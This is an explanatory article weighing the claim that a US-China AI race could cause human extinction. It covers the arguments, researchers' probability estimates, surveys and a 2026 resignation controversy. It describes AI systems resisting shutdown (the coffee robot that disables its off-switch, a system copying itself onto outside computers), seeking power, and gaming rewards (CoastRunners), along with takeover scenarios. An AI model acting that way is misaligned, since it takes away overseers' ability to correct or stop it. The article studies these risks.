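# The claim that human extinction is at stake in the US-China AI race

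## What the claim says and where it came from

Many researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, believe that AI far more capable than people could escape human control, and that every human could die as a result. They also believe that a race between the United States and China to build such AI first makes this more likely, because precautions take time and each side fears losing time to the other. If nobody can control the AI at the end of the race, they argue, neither country has won it. Critics think the claim overstated or unsupported. They attack it at different points, so it helps to lay the argument out as five premises:

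1. Companies may soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, or any organisation of people, at nearly all intellectual work.
2. Superintelligence may escape human control.
3. If it does, everyone could die.
4. A race between the United States and China, and between their companies, makes this ending more likely.
5. So the outcome that each country has most reason to fear is one that both would suffer together, and not the other's victory.

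The first three premises form a chain, so the probability of extinction by this route is the probability that someone builds superintelligence, times the probability that it then escapes control, times the probability that everyone then dies. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance gets a one in eight chance of extinction. A critic therefore needs to refute only one step, but a proponent who concedes that every step is doubtful can still arrive at a higher risk than any airline would accept.

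The fourth premise is independent of the chain. A person may fear superintelligence and still think that rivalry makes little difference to the danger, or even that a long American lead would reduce it. The fifth is really a conclusion, and it needs a comparison that the other four don't supply. An American official could accept that the risk of extinction is real but small, judge Chinese dominance to be much more likely, and worry more about that.

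### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. A single AGI system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and plan its laboratory's experiments as well as the staff who used to do those jobs. A superintelligence would out-think the whole firm, including its best chemist. Some definitions of superintelligence set a lower bar. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Hardin (2026) includes any AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks".

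Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and a system that pursues other goals is misaligned. The computer scientist Stuart Russell teaches the problem with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it concludes that it must disable its off-switch. It reaches this conclusion without being given a goal of survival, because staying on is useful for almost any goal. The owner also wanted to be able to stop the robot, but she forgot to include that in its goal.

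Misalignment alone is not necessarily a disaster. A chatbot that flatters its users when its makers wanted honesty is misaligned, but the makers can retrain it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their wishes. For example, a company might order a shutdown and find that the system has already copied itself onto computers the company doesn't own.

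Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. For example, an AI might find a better training method, which its developers use to train a better AI researcher. They then run thousands of copies of that researcher to look for the next improvement. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026) says this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, though he calls the evidence very uncertain. If the loop is that strong, he expects that six months of fully automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. The first premise depends heavily on this loop, because it is the main reason to expect a short passage from AGI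 to superintelligence. Christiano expects AI research to become fully automated in several months to several years.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and ordinary disaster

Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies, while existential risk is broader. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) defines it as anything that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Extinction is one of his four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches the full technology open to it, reaches it in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it and later permanently ruins its prospects. A future in which people live comfortably under machines they can never remove from power could count as irreparably flawed, which would make it an existential catastrophe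 even if nobody died.

A disaster can be enormous without being an existential catastrophe. Bostrom points out that the Spanish flu and the two world wars scarcely show on a graph of world population over the last century. He borrows a thought experiment from another philosopher, Derek Parfit, with three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the reverse, since the surviving 1% could rebuild, and the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years. Even someone who rejects Parfit's ranking needs to distinguish extinction from a disaster that humanity survives. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be the deadliest event in history, but if civilisation recovered, it would be neither an extinction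 nor an existential catastrophe.

People mix up these categories in conversation, partly because of the phrase p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, is often quoted as giving a figure of 10% to 20%. In one week of September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gave that figure as the chance that AI causes human extinction, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gave it as the odds of "AI-driven catastrophe". A catastrophe could leave billions of survivors, so people who start with the second version and end with the first have changed the claim, usually without noticing.

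### From two books to two public statements

The argument reached a wide readership with *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014). The book's best-known comparison is with gorillas, which are stronger than people but whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas, because people have cleverer brains. If machines surpassed humans in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way. Humans do have the advantage of moving first, because they choose the conditions from which the machines start. The comparison supports the second premise better than the third, because gorillas have lost control of their future but have not gone extinct.

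In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective, and that if the objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine does more damage. He proposes three principles instead, which he sums up in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what people do. A coffee robot built this way would treat its owner's reaching for the off switch as evidence of what she wants, and would let her switch it off. Russell takes the danger very seriously, but he thinks a safe design exists in principle.

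By 2023 people at the leading AI companies were voicing the fear in public. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely. In the same week Christiano, who had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, said he worried that society would come to depend on AI so heavily that it could not function without it, and that the AI would then stop acting in its creators' interest. He did not expect an AI that "comes out of the blue and kills everyone", Fortune (2023) reported.

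On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of three companies then leading the field: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The list on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes several Chinese academics, among them Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their signatures bear on the fifth premise because they show that some researchers on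 both sides of the rivalry had publicly acknowledged a common danger. The statement gives no probability of extinction and proposes no policy, so someone who thought extinction very unlikely, or who wanted to build AI faster than anybody else, could sign it in good conscience.

The second statement, published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, asked for much more. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. According to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, about 65,000 people signed within the month. They included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, as well as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice,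 once Barack Obama's national security adviser. The institute later counted 134,015 signatures. Russell described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures from an industry that itself admits a significant chance of extinction, rather than a ban in the usual sense.

The 2025 statement is weaker evidence of belief in extinction risk than its number of signatories suggests. It does not contain the word "extinction". The press release lists extinction last, after worries that start with lost jobs and lost liberties, and a signatory could have signed because of any of them. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the earlier sentence about extinction, but they did not sign the 2025 statement, which would have stopped their work.

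### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a language model. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the post. Coxon wrote that both companies were behaving irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives" by rushing to build superintelligence that can improve itself. Later in the thread, he said that the developers of AI sincerely think it may kill everyone by the end of the decade, that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded measured in the press admitted in private that they were afraid.

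Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes the part of the thread in which Coxon explains why people keep building something they fear. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to build it first.

This is an account of a race between two companies in San Francisco. China comes up mainly as part of a global race that might follow. Coxon did not think the world was "on track to prevent a global race", and he said that preventing one might take a temporary ban on improving AI models. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said more pointedly that "maybe excessive paranoia of China" inside the industry helps people justify pushing ahead. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what pressure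 to race would do later.

Less than 90 minutes after the first post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. But SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* noted that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries instead about recursive self-improvement.

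Two more Anthropic researchers backed Coxon's account. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes one of them, Samuel Marks, on "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The parenthesis broadens the claim from extinction to something closer to existential risk. The replies are good evidence that people inside the company sincerely hold the fear, which was Coxon's point, but much weaker evidence that the fear is correct, since none of the posts gives an argument that an outsider could check.

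By 14 September, X had recorded 170 million views of Coxon's post and 42 million of Hubinger's, though these figures count displays rather than distinct people. Earlier warnings drew far fewer views. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Within the week, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and President Trump was resisting the idea.

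On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, Christiano published a statement on joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. He shares the underlying fear but chose his words more carefully. He wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and said that if people permanently lose control of superintelligence, "most people could die". That stops short of extinction, and the probabilities in his footnote are for loss of control, not extinction. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* guessed that he had softened his tone because he was now a director.

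If so, he had dropped that restraint by November, when Christiano told an audience in Toronto that an "AI accident" was the likeliest cause of death for most people in the room. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a podcast in which he said he spoke as a private citizen and gave a higher figure than in September, this time for an AI takeover. Press reports then exaggerated his words. In Toronto he had compared the risk of takeover to a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as carelessly as they can. The opening of *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) left out that condition and called the takeover "world-ending", suggesting that a coin toss might be the best available odds of averting it.

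Chief executives had signed a statement of this view in 2023, but it reached the general public only in September 2026, and the reasons are uncertain. Smith admits that he doesn't know, but suggests that people had noticed how capable AI had become. It had just solved a famous open problem in mathematics, and OpenAI's agents had recently broken into another company, Hugging Face. Lichtenberg points to politics. Americans had turned against data centres early in 2026, partly over electricity bills, and by September 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll opposed building them rapidly. People who already distrusted the industry may have been ready to believe the worst of it. But Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, and his post spread much less widely, so the backlash can't be the whole explanation. Hubinger's reply may have mattered as much as anything, because senior employees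 rarely confirm such accusations while still working for the company.

The claim may also have spread mostly by chance. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people encounter it, regardless of the evidence. A small accident of timing, or an early repost by the right account, can start one. Cascades spread true warnings as readily as false ones, so the 170 million views are no guide to whether Coxon is right.

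## How likely researchers think extinction is

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is one of many estimates, which vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who gives an existential catastrophe a 99% chance, with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who thinks the chance is effectively zero. Most of the best-known figures fall between 10% and 25%, but the people who gave them were estimating different things, so the figures may not reflect agreement.

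### What each person is estimating

Each probability of doom needs a specified event and usually a deadline, and some also depend on a condition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes Bengio, Amodei and the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Scher's team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) collects more figures to criticize them. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports what Hinton told the BBC after Coxon resigned. In the table, a dash means the source gives no deadline or condition.

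| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | – | – | Axios |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI wipes out humanity | Ten years | – | Constantin |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | – | Smith |
| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | "It turns out catastrophic" | – | – | Scher and colleagues |
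| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | – | – | Scher and colleagues |
| Musk | 10–30% | Human extinction, by Shendruk's definition | – | – | Shendruk |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near certainty | Everyone dies | – | Someone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods | Scher and colleagues |

Hubinger and Amodei could both say "10%" and still disagree, because Hubinger means extinction while Amodei also counts disasters that humanity survives. If half of the catastrophes Amodei has in mind left no survivors, the 10% at the low end of his range would mean a 5% chance of extinction. Christiano's 10% estimate in November was for an AI takeover within roughly a year, and some people might survive one.

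The time frame makes as much difference. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, while over a century it is about 0.1% a year. A person who gives 10% with no deadline might have either period in mind, or some other period, or none at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so it isn't a forecast of extinction. Someone could accept it and still give a low p(doom) because they expect governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky evidently doesn't expect that, since Shendruk lists his overall p(doom) as above 95%.

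People who repeat these numbers often leave out such details. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, counts Christiano among those who backed the warning, though Christiano had written of an irreversible loss of control. Shendruk criticises this kind of looseness but changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half. Sources also differ on Hinton's own estimate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50%, a figure it takes from Wikipedia.

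More researchers have given numbers recently. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". In October 2026 Alex Turner, who used to work there, told a summit in New Delhi that AI had a one in three chance of killing humanity within ten years, but that this depended on what people did next, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). All of these people chose to announce a figure, whereas a survey can also reach researchers who have never thought about extinction.

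### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most cited survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. About 18,500 addresses worked, and 2,778 people replied between 5 and 24 October 2023, a response rate of 15%.

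Every respondent got a question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so they don't isolate extinction. A respondent who expected humanity to survive but remain powerless would also have given a high probability.

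| Question | Replies | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Long-run effect is "extremely bad", assuming such AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

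In the third row, people asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher answers than people asked the general question. This is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. People got one question or the other at random, so the wording probably caused the difference. A concrete route to disaster may be easier to imagine, or some people may have taken the loss of control as given and estimated only what would follow.

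The mean is two or three times the median in most rows because a minority gave very high answers. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.4%, close to the survey's first row, and the two highest answers would make up nearly three quarters of the total. If those two researchers switched to 100%, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would rise to 24%. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean suits someone who doesn't know which researcher to believe and gives each an equal chance of being right. The fourth question has a lower mean, possibly because respondents had to leave room for four other outcomes.

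Smith reads the survey as showing that more than half of researchers see a significant chance of extinction or something similarly bad. That reading is fair if 5% counts as significant. If significant means at least 10%, only one wording of the survey question produced a majority, and it was a narrow one.

The survey's 15% response rate leaves room for bias, since worried people may have been more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the results may have leaned towards an alarmist view. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Its best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction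 or similar disempowerment. This makes it unlikely that very worried respondents account for the median, though a small group of them could still have raised the mean.

### What has changed since

The answers are three years old, and the respondents had seen ChatGPT but none of the agents of 2026. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon". Grace was still promising them in July 2025, in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version of the paper in October 2025, but it covers only 2022 and 2023.

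In older surveys, the median probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found a median of 2% and a mean of 7% in a survey from 2019. Researchers can come to expect powerful AI sooner without fearing it more. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents moved their forecast for AI that outperforms people at every task from 2060 to 2047, but they became slightly less pessimistic. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

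*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, seems at first to contradict the earlier findings. According to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the survey asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and existential threats were not the main answer. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) puts the share who named them at 3%.

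The headline goes too far, because a researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity may still name fakes first if they think AI is already filling the internet with them. The 2023 respondents had similar priorities, with 86% saying the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The UCL survey shows which concerns come to researchers' minds first, but it doesn't give a probability of extinction. AI Impacts also criticises the survey's 4% response rate, though AI Impacts is hardly neutral about a rival survey.

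*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In a 2023 survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys had different questions and respondents. Researchers could also want a slowdown for reasons other than extinction, such as protecting jobs.

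### Who ends up with a high number

People who specialise in AI safety usually give higher estimates of extinction risk than other AI researchers. Some of the difference must come from selection, because people who think the risk is tiny have little reason to spend a career on it. Polls of safety researchers therefore partly reflect who chose to enter the field.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how strong selection effects might be. It surveyed people at a Harvard event on AI existential risk, using a version of the first question from the 2023 survey. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40% to 60% band. The question differed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023, but these people had also chosen to attend an event about extinction, so they aren't a representative sample of any wider group.

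Selection also works in the other direction. People convinced that AI will kill everyone have a good reason not to build it, so those who do build it should be more optimistic than average. By Coxon's account, though, many people at Anthropic build AI despite that fear. People also adjust what they say to suit their listeners. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* noticed themselves giving unusually low odds of transformative AI to people who might be put off by high ones.

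Differences in knowledge may also explain the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. Those who knew the theory tended to worry more. Proponents can say that understanding the argument makes people worried, while critics can say that people study it because they are already worried. The survey measured each person's views only once, so it can't settle which is right. A better test would present the argument to skeptics for months and track whether they change their minds.

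### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* counts 169 participants, of whom 80 were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting ordinary events such as elections and wars. Participants received background material, including any earlier expert estimates, and argued with one another before giving their final answers.

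According to the journal article by Grace and colleagues, the superforecasters' final median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI specialists' was 3%. Specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave a median of 2%, and generalists in existential risk gave 4.75%. After four months in which each side could hear the other's best case, the AI specialists still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

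The size of the gap is less certain than those medians suggest. The groups were small, and the AI specialists' 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% overlaps the superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. The organisers also used the label "AI expert" somewhat loosely. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* notes that they invited Zach Stein-Perlman as an AI expert although he wasn't one.

Still, these sceptics had heard the argument at length and the specialists had faced clever opponents, yet the two groups didn't converge. So neither proponents nor critics can easily blame the disagreement on the other side not having heard opposing arguments. To find out what was driving the disagreement, the institute then recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried participants for a second round in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes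 that round.

It is too early to judge the forecasts of extinction, but some forecasts about AI progress can now be compared with what happened. Longterm Wiki reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard it reached in July 2025. AI researchers also underestimated progress. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it took three.

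These misses are a reason to trust the superforecasters less on the first premise, that superintelligence may come soon. They do less to support the specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction. Suppose the superforecasters reached 0.38% partly because they gave superintelligence only a 25% chance of arriving this century. If its arrival were certain, their estimate would be four times higher, about 1.5%, which is still half the specialists' estimate. Unless the superforecasters thought superintelligence very unlikely, much of the disagreement must be about whether people would lose control of it and whether they would then die. More accurate forecasts of mathematics medals are little evidence of better judgment on either question.

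### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Some critics think all these figures are worthless. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that forecasters "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers.

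They argue that estimates of extinction risk lack the evidence that normally makes a probability trustworthy. An airline passenger can rely on the odds of a crash because aviation has kept records for a century. There is no such record for extinction by superintelligence, since no species has ever built one, as far as anyone knows. Weather forecasters also have a tested physical model, but nobody has a tested model of how a superintelligence would behave. Proponents such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith have split the risk into steps and multiplied the probabilities, but the probability of each step is still somebody's judgement. The remaining evidence is the forecaster's own track record. Superforecasters have the best one, but they earned it on questions that come up often and resolve within a few years. Checking whether events a forecaster rates at 1% really happen 1% of the time takes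 hundreds of such events, which is impossible for human extinction because it can happen only once.

Survey answers also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Grace and colleagues got an answer of 2047 when they asked when AI would outperform people at all tasks, but 2116 when they asked when it could do all occupations, though the two questions describe almost the same thing. They also cite a much larger effect found by the tournament's organisers. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be more consistent, but given an effect that large, the difference between a survey median of 5% and one of 6% is not meaningful. Averaging the answers doesn't necessarily help, because it cancels only the errors that people make independently.

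AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts aren't reliable but defends asking for them. People used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and a survey can refute that even if all its forecasts are wrong. More importantly, a government can't avoid guessing at the risk. If it lets companies build superintelligence as fast as they like, it is betting that the risk is small enough to accept. A minister who leaves the risk out of a decision because they refuse to estimate it is in practice treating it as zero.

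This reply is partly right, but refusing to use a number is not always the same as using zero. A government could decide that the risk is unknown and still pay for precautions that make sense across a wide range of probabilities, such as independent testing or better security at AI companies. It needs a rough probability only when a precaution is expensive, and a halt to AI development would be very expensive. In that case, it needs to know whether the risk is high enough to justify a halt.

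The objection applies equally to low estimates. If nobody has the evidence to justify 20%, nobody has the evidence to justify 0.38% either, let alone LeCun's zero. A critic who rejects p(doom) on these grounds needs as much of an argument to call the risk negligible as proponents need for their own estimates.

Scher and colleagues think the exact figure hardly matters, because even 10% is far beyond the risk governments tolerate elsewhere. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The point holds even with a much lower estimate. The superforecasters' 0.38%, multiplied by the roughly 8 billion people alive, comes to about 30 million expected deaths.

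However, a probability of extinction can be multiplied by the size of the loss just as easily if someone made it up. If any small probability of extinction justified any precaution, a government would have to guard against every doomsday scenario that anyone could describe. Nuclear regulators can point to reactors, failure rates and past accidents. To justify treating AI the same way, proponents have to show a plausible way for it to go wrong, which polls of researchers can't do.

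## Why superintelligent AI might escape human control

Proponents argue for this premise in steps. AI that can do AI research will speed up its own improvement. Training rewards an AI system for behaving well but doesn't determine the goal behind the behaviour, so the system may end up with a goal its makers didn't intend. Whatever that goal is, the system will probably achieve it more easily if it gains power and avoids shutdown. And if it is much more capable than the people overseeing it, it could win a conflict with them.

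People can also lose control without a conflict. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers use the term "loss of control" and separates active loss, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop overseeing it in any meaningful way. A company that let AI agents run its servers for years, until no employee understood them, would have lost control passively. The two can combine, because a system that seeks control can take it more easily from people who have stopped overseeing it.

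### AI that speeds up AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good described recursive self-improvement in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". AI researchers are divided about the idea. Surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent each time gave this argument a 41% to 60% chance of being broadly correct.

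Whether AI that improves itself causes an intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) starts from a formula economists often use, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is a measure of AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a constant. If r is 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed of improvement, and capability grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest. If r is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is greater than 1, doubling the capability more than doubles the speed, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to actually become infinite. They expect the formula to fail at some point, but perhaps only after AI has far surpassed people.

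The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this loop can produce an intelligence explosion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the possibility seriously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), but they cite his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) as perhaps one of the strongest arguments against it. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Progress also runs into bottlenecks, since an AI that designs experiments a thousand times faster must still wait for the results. Exponential growth in computing power has also often produced only linear gains in performance, for example at chess.

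Ord's analysis supports Thorstad on the singularity, though for a different reason. He looks at the generation time, which is how long it takes one AI system to help build a better one. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run on the faster computers, so they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The times add up to four years, when the speed would become infinite. But this works only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that it can. Developers might improve the software around a model in seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and replacing today's chipmaking technology could take decades.

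A minimum generation time keeps growth from becoming infinite but still allows it to be very fast. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example could take less than three months, computers would still become 16 times faster every year. Ord expects something like this if the loop takes off at all, with growth speeding up until the generation time can't fall any further, then continuing exponentially at a fast rate, and finally leveling off. He also gives a reason to doubt the chess example. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in a program's rating means exponential growth in its odds of beating a given opponent.

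The danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion either. If AI only made research ten times faster, developers would make a decade of progress every year. Ord worries that capabilities would then advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond, and that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Thorstad's arguments make a tenfold speed-up seem less likely, but they don't rule it out, because a company can run many AI researchers at once. Even without that speed-up, superintelligence may still arrive later, and people would have more time to prepare but would still have to control it.

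### What training leaves open

Developers adjust billions of numbers inside a language model until its outputs score well on some measure. They keep whatever produces the high scores and don't write a goal into the model.

AI systems sometimes score well on the measure they are given without doing what their designers intended. OpenAI once trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to score more by going in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, and never headed for the finish line. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, calls this specification gaming and found strong evidence that it happens. One database lists more than 70 examples. Most come from games and simulations, but some have hurt people. A health-care system in 2019 used patients' predicted costs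 to estimate how ill they were. Because unequal access to care meant less money was spent on Black patients, the system rated them as healthier than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

Even with the right measure, a system can learn a different goal that happens to earn the same score. Researchers trained one agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Hadshar found much weaker evidence for this problem, known as goal misgeneralisation. All the examples she found were demonstrations, and none had caused real harm. The researchers could also observe only the agents' behaviour, which doesn't show whether an agent that heads for the corner has a goal or just a habit.

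Yudkowsky and Soares base their strong version of the argument mainly on goal misgeneralisation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them with tastes that only roughly matched that standard. People love ice cream, and they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An alien who studied early humans could hardly have predicted either. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence's goals would be just as hard to predict from its training, and that almost none of the goals it might end up with would be good for people.

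The comparison with evolution is useful but imperfect, because evolution had no plan, whereas developers can choose what a system learns from, test it and retrain it. Carlsmith (2021) thinks it plausible, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, that developers could make a lot of progress just by training hard against any power-seeking they observe. A system with badly wrong goals may also be bad at its job. Hadshar describes a system that learned to treat rulers in photographs of tumours as a sign of cancer. It would do badly on a wider range of patients, and a hospital would have good reason to stop using it.

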